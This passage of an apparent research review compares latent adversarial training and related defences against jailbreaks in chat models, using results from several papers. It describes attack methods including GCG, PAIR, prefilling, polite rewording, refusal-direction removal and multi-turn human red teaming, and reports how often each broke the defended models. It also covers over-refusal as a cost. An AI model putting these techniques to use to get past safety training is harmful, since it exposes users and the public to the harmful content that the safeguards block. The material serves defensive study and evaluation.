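However, embedding-space training without LAT shows nearly the same pattern. Averaged over the five attacks, the success rate was 0.130 after refusal training, 0.020 after adding embedding-space training and 0.013 after adding LAT as well. Embedding-space training accounts for about 95% of the drop, but LAT might have achieved much of the same drop if the researchers had added it first. The table has no column for LAT alone, so it shows only that LAT had little left to remove after embedding-space training.

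Even that small gain is uncertain. On PAIR, prefilling and AutoPrompt, the difference between the last two columns is smaller than its standard error. On GCG, it is about 2.4 standard errors. With only three runs per method, two equally good methods would show a gap that large about 7% of the time, and comparing several attacks makes it more likely that at least one will show such a gap by chance.

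### A different grader, a larger contribution

An appendix repeats the comparison with the automatic grader from *HarmBench*, which tends to count more attacks as successful. Sheshadri and colleagues write that the overall trends stay similar. The ranking of the methods is mostly the same, but LAT's own contribution looks quite different.

| Attack on Llama-2 | StrongReject: without LAT | StrongReject: with LAT | HarmBench: without LAT | HarmBench: with LAT |
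|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.177 | 0.050 |
| Prefilling | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| AutoPrompt | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| GCG | 0.019 | 0.007 | 0.080 | 0.018 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Both models in each pair also had refusal training and embedding-space training. LAT reduced PAIR's success by a factor of 3.5 as measured by the HarmBench grader, and the difference was many times its standard error. But LAT made almost no difference when StrongReject was the grader.

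Neither grader settles the question. StrongReject's designers wanted to avoid counting failed attacks as successes, but when Sheshadri and colleagues checked its results by hand, they estimated that in some cases most of the successes it counted might be false. A measured rate of 0.025 could therefore correspond to a true rate below 0.0125, and a difference of 0.005 between two such rates means little. The HarmBench grader counts many more successes, and the paper gives no error rate for it. If the additional PAIR successes are real, LAT protects the model from many rewordings that embedding-space training does not. If they are mostly false, LAT may have changed how the model words its evasions without making it much safer. Having people read a sample of both models' replies to PAIR could have settled this.

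Another reason the PAIR result matters more than the GCG result is that PAIR does not use the model's gradients. GCG and AutoPrompt do, so a defence can defeat them by making the gradients misleading, even if harmful prompts still exist. The researcher Nicholas Carlini argued in 2024 that it is unclear how to check whether a language model is robust, because finding adversarial text requires a hard search over discrete strings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which lists LAT among the defences against jailbreaks, repeats his point. A GCG success rate near zero shows that GCG's search failed, but a better search might succeed.

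Adding LAT to embedding-space training also lowered Llama-2's score on MT-Bench, which grades answers to open-ended questions, from 0.622 to 0.586. The drop is nearly five standard errors, which makes it better established than any of LAT's robustness gains as measured by StrongReject. The two other measures of ordinary performance improved. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, rose from 0.448 to 0.454, and the share of harmless requests that the model answered rose from 0.944 to 0.962, though the second increase is within the noise.

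### The cost compared with R2D2

Sheshadri and colleagues state in the abstract of their 2025 *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* paper that targeted LAT outperforms R2D2 "with orders of magnitude less compute". They measured compute by counting forward passes, which turn an input into an output, and backward passes, which calculate how a change to any number inside the network would affect the loss. The full method needed 9 times as many passes as plain refusal training. R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many, about 730 times the full method's total.

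R2D2 needs so many passes because GCG tests a large number of candidate strings each time it changes a few tokens, whereas a latent adversary follows the gradient directly. But a GPU can process many candidates at once, so the difference in computing time is smaller than the difference in passes. The researchers found that the full method used about 36 times fewer GPU hours than R2D2, which is still a large saving, though about a twentieth of what the pass count implies. Their R2D2 runs used eight GPUs for less than twelve hours, or fewer than 96 GPU hours, so the full method must have taken less than three GPU hours.

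LAT accounts for only part of the saving. Embedding-space training without LAT also took 9, because its adversary follows gradients too. Adding LAT did not raise the count, presumably because one backward pass supplies the gradients at the embeddings and all four layers. A developer who already uses embedding-space training could therefore try LAT with almost no additional compute, so even a small gain in robustness would be worth having if the loss in answer quality is acceptable.

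Later work has confirmed that R2D2 protects against some attacks better than others. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) covers three small, highly vulnerable models trained with R2D2, this time against the SimpleAdaptive attack. The average attack success rate fell from 58% to 10%. SimpleAdaptive stopped working altogether and attacks with similar prompts almost never worked, but PAIR still succeeded 21% of the time. R2D2 hardly affected Crescendo, an attack that leads the model towards the harmful request over several turns.

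LAT's advantage over R2D2 on PAIR is a real but limited achievement, since PAIR is one of R2D2's known weak points. None of the six tests that Sheshadri and colleagues ran spreads a request over several turns, so they don't show whether LAT shares R2D2's weakness against attacks like Crescendo.

### Llama-3 and the loss of general ability

The original Llama-3 was much more vulnerable to prefilling than Llama-2. The researchers trained it with refusal training and with the full method. They also ran a version of the full method with an untargeted adversary. They did not test R2D2 on it, and they did not test embedding-space training without LAT. These are the success rates according to StrongReject, with MMLU accuracy in the last column:

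| Training of Llama-3-8B-instruct | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot with GCG | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.089 | 0.488 | 0.151 | 0.197 | 0.165 | 0.638 |
| Refusal training | 0.143 | 0.135 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.639 |
| Full method, untargeted | 0.099 | 0.375 | 0.007 | 0.076 | 0.000 | 0.636 |
| Full method, targeted | 0.033 | 0.068 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.613 |

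Refusal training made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, even though it helped against the four other attacks. A model can evidently get better at refusing plain requests while still often complying with reworded ones. The targeted full method reduced PAIR's success rate to 0.033, less than a quarter of the rate after refusal training. The drop was even steeper by the HarmBench grader, from 0.603 to 0.093. So by both graders' scores, something in the full method protects the model against unseen rewordings. The Llama-3 results cannot show how much of this protection is due to LAT, because every run with LAT also used embedding-space training.

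The protection lowered MMLU accuracy from 0.638 to 0.613, while refusal training alone did not lower it. Guessing gives 0.25 on MMLU's four-option questions, so the protected model lost about 6% of its advantage over guessing. Its MT-Bench score fell by 0.010, and it still answered 99.8% of harmless requests.

That last figure probably understates how common over-refusal would be in use. The researchers sensibly tested for it with harmless requests that GPT-4 wrote in the style of the harmful ones, but they counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. A reply that avoided the question without using those phrases would count as an answer.

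The researchers also tried to jailbreak the fully trained Llama-3 model by hand. They found it relatively difficult, but some prompting strategies worked. This is consistent with the low rates in the table, which are averages over particular automated attacks and don't measure what a person can find. The researchers put the model online for others to attack, describing it as a demonstration of one technique, not a product with every available defence.

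Both models in the experiment had fewer than ten billion parameters, which the researchers list as a limitation. A larger model could be more robust because it may have more capacity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, or less robust because it may understand encoded or indirect requests that an 8-billion-parameter model could not follow.

### Why the target matters

The untargeted row of the Llama-3 table tests whether the adversary needs a target reply. This adversary tried only to stop the model from refusing, without steering it towards the harmful reply. General performance hardly suffered, and MMLU accuracy stayed at 0.636. But prefilling attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 6.8% after training with a targeted adversary, and GCG attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time, compared with 0.9%.

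Sheshadri and colleagues point out that untargeted LAT did much worse than targeted LAT on these two attacks. It also did worse on both than refusal training with no adversary. Prefilling succeeded almost three times as often after untargeted LAT as after refusal training, even though untargeted LAT used nine times as much compute. Averaged over the five attacks, the attack success rate was 0.072 after refusal training and 0.111 after untargeted LAT, although untargeted LAT did help against PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking.

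The training loss may explain this. An untargeted adversary can prevent a refusal by disrupting the model's output generally, and a disrupted model may give the tokens of a coherent harmful reply a low probability. The loss pushes each harmful token down in proportion to its probability, so the push would then be weaker than in plain refusal training, where a harmful reply that has already begun is quite likely to continue. The model would get less training in breaking off a harmful reply, which is what prefilling tests. A targeted adversary instead makes the harmful reply as likely as it can. This account fits the prefilling results, but the researchers did not test it, which they could have done by recording the probability of the harmful tokens under each kind of perturbation.

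The paper doesn't specify whether the embedding perturbation also became untargeted, or whether the researchers searched for a new bound for the untargeted adversary. A bound that works well for a targeted adversary might be too large or too small for an untargeted one, which could explain some of the gap. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since the gap on prefilling is about twelve times its standard error.

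Developers of chat models can supply harmful replies as targets fairly easily, by listing many kinds of harmful request and having another model answer them. But all five attacks were aimed at eliciting generally familiar kinds of harmful reply, so the experiment did not test whether the protection extends to kinds of harm missing from the training data.

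## Variants that change where the perturbation acts or what data it uses

According to one of the two graders that Sheshadri and colleagues used, Llama-2 got almost all of its robustness from embedding-space training and very little from latent perturbations. If that holds in general, developers could perturb only the embeddings, and the argument that abstract concepts deeper in the network make a better target would be much weaker. Several groups have since moved the perturbation to other parts of the network. One group also replaced the harmful training requests with statements about personality, so that the model was not trained on any harmful requests.

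### Perturbing only the embeddings

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) asked whether training on perturbed embeddings protects a chat model against attacks written in ordinary text. Their adversary resembles the one in targeted LAT, but it changes only the vectors for the request's tokens. It takes ten steps towards a given harmful reply and may move each vector by a set fraction of the average embedding's length, which they list as 5% to 30% depending on the model.

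For a request $x$ with refusal $c$ and harmful reply $r$, the trainer minimises

$$-\log P(c\mid x,\delta)+\log P(r\mid x,\delta)$$

and also trains on harmless conversations. In Sheshadri and colleagues' loss, the push against a harmful token weakens as its probability $p$ falls. Here the push is proportional to $1-p$ and stays strong after the token has become very unlikely. In early runs this term dominated the training and the models stopped answering harmless requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues added a cut-off. They had tried the other form too, but found no setting that gave a robust model with any usefulness left. Sheshadri and colleagues did get useful models with it, so the right loss seems to depend on the rest of the recipe.

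The researchers trained five models this way and attacked them with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. The training included no text attacks, so all three were held out. The table gives attack success rates in percent before and after training. MT-Bench scores are out of 10, and the last column gives the share of harmless requests the model answered.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
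|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 5.76 → 4.64 | 100 → 100 |
| Phi-3-mini | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 8.14 → 7.39 | 97.5 → 65 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 6.74 → 5.81 | 100 → 100 |
| Zephyr-7B | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 | 7.28 → 5.51 | 100 → 99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 6.27 → 6.04 | 97.5 → 95 |

(The appendix labels the trained Zephyr as a different variant, but the main text gives the same PAIR rate for this method.)

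GCG became much less successful against every model. PAIR, which rewords the whole request, still worked 77.5% of the time on Mistral and just as often as before on Phi-3. Each rate comes from only 40 requests, so one request changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points, but that sample is large enough to show a large drop in PAIR's success on those two models if there had been one.

Xhonneux and colleagues' second version of the method, CAPO, compares the model's preferences with those of the original model and needs no harmless conversations. On Phi-3, it reduced the success rates of GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR to zero. The main text describes this model as 100% robust to every attack conducted, but the appendix reports that a prompt filled with examples of compliance still worked 17.5% of the time. Fine-tuning with the same preference loss but no adversary changed the number of requests on which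 GCG succeeded by at most one, so the perturbations were essential to this version.

Xhonneux and colleagues report that R2D2 uses 299 times as much compute as CAPO, one version of their training. For the version in the table, their counts of forward and backward passes give a factor of about 708, close to the factor of about 730 from Sheshadri and colleagues' counts.

Their most useful finding about unseen inputs came from chatting with the trained models. Harmful training requests are mostly commands, and both their own models and the R2D2 model tended to refuse commands but accept the same requests phrased more politely. The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of harmless requests phrased as commands. Polite versions of harmful requests succeeded against it 12.5% of the time, although GCG and AutoDAN never did. They worked 15% of the time on the trained Mistral and never on the trained Zephyr.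 These models had partly learned to respond to a request's grammar, which is consistent with the earlier concern about shortcut learning.

Standard tests can miss this because they often leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user. When the researchers put MMLU's questions inside the template, the trained Zephyr refused 217 of 5,700 and the R2D2 model refused 308, while several untrained models refused none.

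A later retest found a larger loss of usefulness. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) trained six models on perturbed embeddings and attacked each with a hundred requests, trying each jailbreak prompt five times. Averaged over the models, GCG's success rate fell from 54% to 14% and PAIR's from 42% to 10%. To measure usefulness, they had a language model compare the models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model, adjusting for length, and the average win rate fell from 83% to 47%.

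The results on Mistral show this trade-off. PAIR's success rate against Fu and Wang's trained model was 12%, far lower than against Xhonneux and colleagues' model, but the win rate of Fu and Wang's model fell from 91% to 16%. The two groups used different releases of Mistral and adapted different weights, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, neither group produced a model that both resisted rewording and stayed useful.

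### Why vectors that match no text can protect against text

It is odd that this training works on text attacks at all. If two token embeddings of average length are at right angles, as random vectors in many dimensions nearly are, they are 1.4 times that length apart. An adversary bounded at 5% of the length can cover about one twenty-eighth of that distance, which is too little to turn one token into another. Text attacks therefore lie outside the region the training covered, and any protection against them has to come from generalisation.

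Fu and Wang offer a mathematical explanation based on in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. They study a much simplified transformer with one layer of linear attention. Each prompt contains $N$ input-output pairs that follow a linear rule, then a new input whose output the model must predict. The rule changes from prompt to prompt. An embedding matrix $W$ converts each input to a vector before the attention layer.

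During training, an adversary may shift every embedded example by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, an attacker instead alters the last $M$ raw inputs by up to $\rho$ each, much as a jailbreak suffix changes the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang prove that the expected squared error $R$ under this attack satisfies

$$R\le O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

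where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained matrix $W$, the factors by which it stretches different directions. Because $\epsilon$ appears only in the denominator, a larger perturbation in training lowers the limit on the error that an input attack can cause.

With a single stretch factor of 1, the fraction $\sigma^4/(\sigma^4+\epsilon^4)$ falls from 1 without perturbations to 0.5 at $\epsilon=1$ and 0.06 at $\epsilon=2$. But the bound depends on the trained matrix, and training can change the stretch factor. If it doubles to 2, the fraction at $\epsilon=2$ returns to 0.5. The network can therefore cancel the effect of the perturbations by enlarging its embeddings, which the toy model above also allowed.

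The constant $O(1)$ also matters because, for a fixed $W$, a very large $\epsilon$ drives the model's predictions towards zero. A model that always predicts zero is immune to any attack on its prompt but useless, like a chat model that refuses everything. The theorem explains how robustness can carry over from embeddings to inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that the model stays useful. It also can't show whether perturbing a middle layer would be better, because the simplified transformer has only one layer.

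Fu and Wang tried to confirm the theory by adding a penalty that evens out the singular values of the embedding matrix. With the penalty, the usefulness of Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama, rose from a 37% win rate to 65%, but PAIR's success rate also rose from 8% to 16%. On Llama-2, the penalty cut PAIR's success rate from 13% to 5% with almost no loss of usefulness. On their Llama-3.1 model, usefulness fell from 46% to 30%. However, they also reduced the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1 in the runs with the penalty, which could account for much of the recovered usefulness. Varying the strength of the penalty fivefold had no consistent effect on robustness or usefulness. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

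### What text attacks add

*MixAT* (2025), by Dékány and colleagues, describes a method that trains on both perturbed embeddings and real text attacks, and concludes that using either kind alone limits how well the defence generalises. Models trained on both, including large ones, were more robust across a wide range of attacks. This suggests that each kind of attack reaches failures the other misses, which fits the results for PAIR above, where a reworded request could take a model outside anything its embedding adversary had tried. However, a mixture also gives the model more varied training examples, and that variety alone could produce some of the improvement.

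*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared LAT with R2D2 on Pythia, a small language model that had been turned into a text classifier. On film reviews, ten-token GCG strings fooled the LAT model 14% of the time and the R2D2 model 19%. On PasswordMatch, an artificial task whose inputs are only 12 to 20 tokens long, they fooled the R2D2 model 4% of the time and the LAT model 88%, which is only slightly below the 92% rate without any defence.

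R2D2 had an advantage over LAT because it trained on GCG strings. But that advantage was the same on both tasks, so it cannot by itself explain the reversal. He and colleagues suggest that latent training transfers poorly when the added string is about as long as the prompt. In the toy model, such a string probably shifts the activations well past the training bound. On a third task, spam detection, GCG succeeded 29% of the time after LAT and 11% after R2D2, so training on text also did better on inputs that were not short.

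### Does it help to go deeper?

He and colleagues also compared LAT with embedding-space training on the film reviews. The table shows the share of about 100 reviews that GCG caused the classifier to mislabel.

| Classifier | No defence | Embedding-space training | LAT | Layer that LAT perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 8 |
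| Pythia-1.4B | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 4 |

LAT did better on all three, but only the gap for Qwen is much larger than the sampling error. LAT also had several advantages unrelated to depth. Its runs updated every weight in the model, while embedding-space training updated less than 1% of them. The researchers searched over layers and bounds for LAT and reported the best result, but used one fixed bound for the embeddings. They also confined LAT's perturbations to the last 20 tokens, where the test attacks add their strings. The results suggest that a latent adversary can be at least as good as an embedding one for classifiers, but they don't isolate the reason. The best layers were all within roughly the first quarter of the network, so they don't support the idea that the middle layers are special.

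A comparison on chat models is more favourable to perturbing deeper layers, at least for reworded requests. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) attacked Llama-3-8B before and after each kind of training. PAIR succeeded 25% of the time on the original model, 26% after embedding-space training and 2% after LAT. For TAP, a relative of PAIR that explores several rewordings in parallel, the rates were 26%, 19% and 6%. Sheshadri and colleagues' PAIR results on Llama-2 show the same pattern when the HarmBench grader scores them. However, Le and colleagues trained their LAT model on nine times as many harmful examples as their embedding-space model, so depth was again only one of several differences.

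*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of how the perturbation's depth affects robustness. The study trained the chat model Qwen3-8B on the personality statements described below, keeping the data and method constant and perturbing one layer at a time. Perturbing layers 8 to 16 reduced attack success the most, while perturbing the embeddings or the final layers worked markedly less well. Perturbing the embeddings and four spaced layers together reached the same robustness in fewer steps than perturbing any single layer.

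This is the best evidence so far that LAT's benefit depends partly on the middle layers, and it agrees with Jermyn's warning about perturbing close to the output. But activations differ in scale between layers, and Merzouk and colleagues mention no adjustment for this, so the same bound could have been too loose at one depth and too tight at another. They report that a larger bound always lowered attack success but helped little beyond a length of 1, and their main runs used 6. The bound was therefore probably not too tight in the middle layers, but it could still have been unsuitable for the embeddings.

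He and colleagues report a separate finding about layers, which concerns where to place the defence. To save compute, LAT-ReFT freezes the network and trains only a small correction to the activations at one layer. In the main runs, the correction amounts to at most 0.02% of the model's size. Correcting only the last token, from which the classifier reads its answer, was not enough. On Pythia, GCG attacks still succeeded 61% of the time, and extending the correction to the last 20 tokens reduced the rate to 26%. They prove that correcting a single token fails in general because attention at the next layer copies information from neighbouring tokens into the last one, including the uncorrected part of the attack.

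Placing the correction late in the network also worked badly, because by then the attack's effects had spread through many layers. When a pruned model generated the perturbations, LAT-ReFT used 29.6% less compute per step than LAT, but GCG succeeded more often than it did after LAT on all three film-review classifiers, including 15% of the time compared with 2% on Llama-3.1. He et al. have not tried the method on jailbreaks, which require a model that generates text.

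### Removing the refusal direction

Gradient search is one way to find a damaging perturbation. For refusals, interpretability research suggests a more direct way. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues subtracted chat models' average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones to get a direction in the residual stream. Removing the activations' component along this direction made the models largely stop refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless requests too. Refusal thus depends largely on one direction out of thousands, which is consistent with the view that safety training changes a model only superficially.

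In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (2024), Yu and colleagues found that different kinds of jailbreak work in part by suppressing the same refusal direction in the model's activations. They argue that removing this direction approximates the worst an attacker can do to the model's safety. Instead of using gradients to search for a perturbation, their method removes the direction while the model processes a harmful request and trains the model to refuse. They report that this made three chat models considerably more robust to a range of attacks, with much less compute than earlier adversarial training.

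The toy model from the first section refuses when $3a+4b+c$ is positive, so its refusal direction is $(3,4)$, and removing that direction leaves only $c$. Any positive $c$ is then enough for the model to refuse. With $c=1$, the model still answers the harmless request at $(-0.5,-0.5)$, whose score is $-2.5$. LAT with a bound of 2.1 required a $c$ above 3.5, which made the model refuse that request. But with $c=1$ the unknown trigger still works, because it lowers the harmful request's score by 8, from 8 to exactly 0, while removing the direction lowers it by only 7. Training against the removal takes less compute than LAT, but it protects the model only if real attacks lower the score by no more than the removal does, and a real attack may also work through some other direction.

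Abbas and colleagues examined how LAT itself affects this direction in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025). They compared versions of Llama-2-7B trained with LAT, embedding-space training and ordinary safety fine-tuning. For each version, they took the differences between activations on harmful and harmless requests and measured how many directions were needed to describe them. LAT concentrated the refusal signal in two leading directions, which accounted for about 75% of the variation, a much larger share than in the other two models.

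The LAT model held up better than the other two when the researchers removed a refusal direction measured on a different model, but it was the most vulnerable of the three when they removed the direction measured on the LAT model itself. This attack requires access to the model's internals, so the result lies outside the threat that Casper and colleagues set out to address, but it matters for any model whose weights are public. It also counts against the hope that LAT removes harmful capabilities instead of suppressing them, since the LAT model evidently still had the capability and refusal still depended on very few directions. LAT made the refusal signal cleaner, which justifies the word "improves" in the title, but this also makes the signal easier to find and remove.

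### Training data that mentions no harm

All of the chat-model defences above train on harmful requests, so their tests change the form of a request more than its subject. Latent personality alignment removes this overlap between training and test subjects by applying LAT to short statements from personality questionnaires. Le and colleagues proposed it in May 2026, and Merzouk and colleagues, an overlapping team, published a revised version in July. Neither version trains on harmful requests or refusals.

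Both papers use 66 statements, but the sets differ. In the May paper, the model learned to agree with 45 desirable statements, about traits such as conscientiousness, and to disagree with 21 undesirable ones. In the July paper, all 66 were undesirable, such as "I insult people", and the model learned to disagree with every one. The adversary pushes the activations towards agreement, and the trainer updates the model to disagree anyway. Ordinary LAT uses 4,947 harmful prompts and 165,297 harmless ones, according to the July paper, while training on the statements takes only minutes on one GPU.

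The researchers then tested the models on harmful requests from HarmBench, with and without jailbreaks. These are the May success rates, along with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

| Model and training | Direct request | GCG | PAIR | TAP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, original | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.754 |
| Llama-3, LAT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.458 |
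| Llama-3, personality statements | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.737 |
| Llama-2, original | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.244 |
| Llama-2, LAT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Llama-2, personality statements | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.243 |

On Llama-3, using a few dozen sentences about character protected the model almost as well as using thousands of harmful requests, and the model kept nearly all of its maths ability. The same approach made little difference on Llama-2. Le and colleagues lowered Llama-2's attack success rates further with longer training, to 0.16 for GCG and 0.06 for PAIR, but its score on harmless requests fell from 0.79 to 0.60.

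The July results for Mistral, which starts with much weaker safety training, were mixed. After eight training steps, GCG's success rate fell from 78% to 3% and PAIR's from 73% to 25%, but direct requests still worked 33% of the time. Adding an optimised string therefore made a harmful request less likely to succeed. Merzouk and colleagues report an average reduction of 82%, but that average includes five jailbreaks that all now worked less often than a direct request. An attacker who chose the most effective method would still succeed at least 33% of the time.

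Generic reluctance could explain much of the protection, because the model is trained to say that it does not agree. Both papers test for this with OR-Bench-Hard, a set of a thousand harmless prompts that look harmful. In May, the LAT model refused 99.6% of them and the personality-trained model refused 97.3%. Le and colleagues call this better calibration, but a user with such a question would hardly notice the difference. The July result for Qwen3-8B is much better. The original model refused 53%, the personality-trained model 66% and the LAT model 99%. Reluctance alone can't account for the protection on Qwen, though refusing 13 percentage points more than the original model is a real drawback. The LAT figures also support the earlier suspicion that Sheshadri and colleagues' own test of over-refusal was too easy.

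The role of personality is less clear. When Merzouk and colleagues shuffled the answers, used traits unrelated to safety, or trained the model to agree with the bad statements and disagree with the good ones, direct requests eventually failed just as often, but general ability suffered far more. In May, by contrast, reversing the answers had made Llama-3 more vulnerable to TAP than the original model was, with an attack success rate of 0.38. Something about latent training on short answers can evidently suppress harmful replies whatever the statements are, and the choice of statements mainly affects how much the training damages other abilities. Merzouk and colleagues propose checking whether the direction their method strengthens is the same as the refusal direction, but they have not yet done so.

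The instructions before each training statement end with a sentence that permits the model to decline and gives it a ready-made refusal. That sentence doesn't explain the original result, because after retraining without it, direct requests succeeded at a similar rate, 4%.

The results for ordinary LAT in both papers need caution because the researchers were testing a rival to their own method. In the July paper, they stopped LAT training when the model's usefulness began to fall, and they acknowledge that this left it more vulnerable than in the original paper. In the May paper, their LAT version of Llama-2 scored 0.13 on harmless requests and 0.189 on MT-Bench, far below the 0.586 that Sheshadri and colleagues' version scored on MT-Bench. A nearly perfect defence is unremarkable in a model that barely answers anything. The Llama-3 baseline looks more faithful, as its MMLU accuracy of 0.613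 matches the original. It also shows a steep loss on GSM8K, which Sheshadri and colleagues had not measured.

### The variants side by side

The first three rows below come from a single test by Le and colleagues, so they are roughly comparable. Results marked with an asterisk come from other models, graders or sets of requests and are not comparable with any other row.

| Variant | Where the perturbation acts | Training data | Held-out test | Attack success | Cost |
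|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding-space training, Le and colleagues | Token embeddings | 500 harmful and 200,000 harmless examples | PAIR on Llama-3 | 0.25 → 0.26 | GSM8K 0.754 → 0.677 |
| LAT, Le and colleagues | Latent activations | 4,500 harmful and 150,000 harmless examples | PAIR on Llama-3 | 0.25 → 0.02 | GSM8K 0.754 → 0.458 |
| Personality statements, Le and colleagues | Latent activations | 66 statements | PAIR on Llama-3 | 0.25 → 0.03 | GSM8K 0.754 → 0.737 |
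| Personality statements, Merzouk and colleagues* | Embeddings and four layers | 66 undesirable statements | PAIR on Mistral | 0.73 → 0.25 | On Qwen3, over-refusal 53% → 66% |
| Embedding-space training, Xhonneux and colleagues* | Token embeddings | Harmful requests and harmless conversations | PAIR on five models | Drop of 0 to 77.5 points | MT-Bench down 0.23 to 1.77 out of 10 |
| Embedding-space training, Fu and Wang* | Token embeddings | Harmful requests and harmless conversations | PAIR, average of six models | 42% → 10% | Win rate 83% → 47% |
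| *MixAT** | Embeddings, combined with text attacks | Harmful requests | Wide range of attacks | Lower than with either kind alone | No comparable figure |
| LAT for classifiers, He and colleagues* | Last 20 tokens at an early layer | Film reviews | GCG on three models | 97–99% → 2–14% | Accuracy down 1 to 5 points |
| Refusal feature training, Yu and colleagues* | Refusal direction, removed | Harmful requests with refusals | Range of jailbreaks on three models | Considerably lower | No comparable figure |

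## How the trained models held up against human red teams and later tests

Nearly all the attacks described so far were automated and used a single message. A person can instead talk to a chatbot, notice what it refuses and try something else. In August 2024, a month after Sheshadri and colleagues released their results, researchers at the data company Scale AI tested Llama-3-8B trained with LAT this way. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that experienced red teamers got harmful replies to 75.4% of the requests, while six automated attacks together succeeded on 10%.

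### Human attackers and automated attacks on the same models

The test used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, leaving out those about copyright. Li and colleagues attacked four defences, all built on Llama-3-8B-instruct:

- LAT;
- RR (representation rerouting), also called circuit breakers, which trains the model so that its activations on harmful text are at right angles to what they used to be, often turning the reply into gibberish;
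- CYGNET, a closed model from the company Gray Swan AI that also uses circuit breakers;
- DERTA, which trains the model to refuse even when it is already partway through a harmful reply.

They left out defences trained against a particular attack, which excluded R2D2.

The red teamers worked through a chat window. They could not see the model's internals or output probabilities, or write the opening of its replies. They could send unlimited messages and choose among three levels of randomness in the output. Each red teamer had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first succeeded only partly, a second tried without seeing the first one's work. A reviewer then checked each claimed success, and a third red teamer tried if it was rejected. Finally, GPT-4o had to classify the reply as harmful.

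Four of the six automated attacks, PAIR, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and Zero-Shot, needed only the model's outputs. GPTFuzzer varies existing jailbreak templates, and Zero-Shot uses another language model to write the attack. GCG and AutoPrompt also used the model's gradients, which the red teamers did not have. The table gives success rates in percent. "Six combined" counts a request as broken if at least one of the six attacks succeeded on it.

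| Attack | LAT | RR | DERTA | CYGNET* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.0 | 0.4 | 29.6 | 0.0 |
| AutoPrompt | 0.0 | 1.2 | 23.8 | – |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.0 | 0.8 | 34.2 | – |
| GCG | 2.9 | 2.9 | 35.0 | 0.0 |
| Zero-Shot | 3.8 | 1.7 | 16.2 | – |
| PAIR | 5.8 | 5.4 | 29.6 | 0.0 |
| Six combined | 10.0 | 8.3 | 68.3 | – |
| Human red teamers | 75.4 | 51.7 | 87.9 | 70.4 |

(*CYGNET's automated results come from its developers, who may have used a different system prompt.)

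The automated results are better evidence of LAT's robustness to new attack algorithms than the original paper could provide. They come from outside the group that developed the method, and they agree with the low single-turn rates that Sheshadri and colleagues reported. AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and Zero-Shot were not in the original tests, so scores on them are unlikely to have influenced the choice of perturbation bound. Two of them never succeeded in 240 attempts, and the third succeeded nine times.

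The models held up much worse against human red teamers than against automated attacks. On the three open models, the red teamers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. The gap was largest on the LAT model, where the automated attacks succeeded on 24 requests and the red teamers on 181.

### How fair is the comparison?

Li and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated rates directly. The red teamers had many turns and could adapt to each reply, and sometimes a second or third person tried again. The automated attacks ran with HarmBench's default settings and stopped after a fixed number of steps. Human red teaming also costs orders of magnitude more, so a comparison at equal cost might look different.

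The grading probably understated the success rate of the human attacks. For the automated attacks, GPT-4o screened the replies first, and a person checked those it flagged. This screening probably missed few successes, since human graders found no harmful replies in a sample of 100 that GPT-4o had passed as harmless. For the human attacks, GPT-4o graded last and rejected some successes that reviewers had approved, accepting only 88.7% of those against the LAT model. Without that last filter, the human success rate would have been about 85%.

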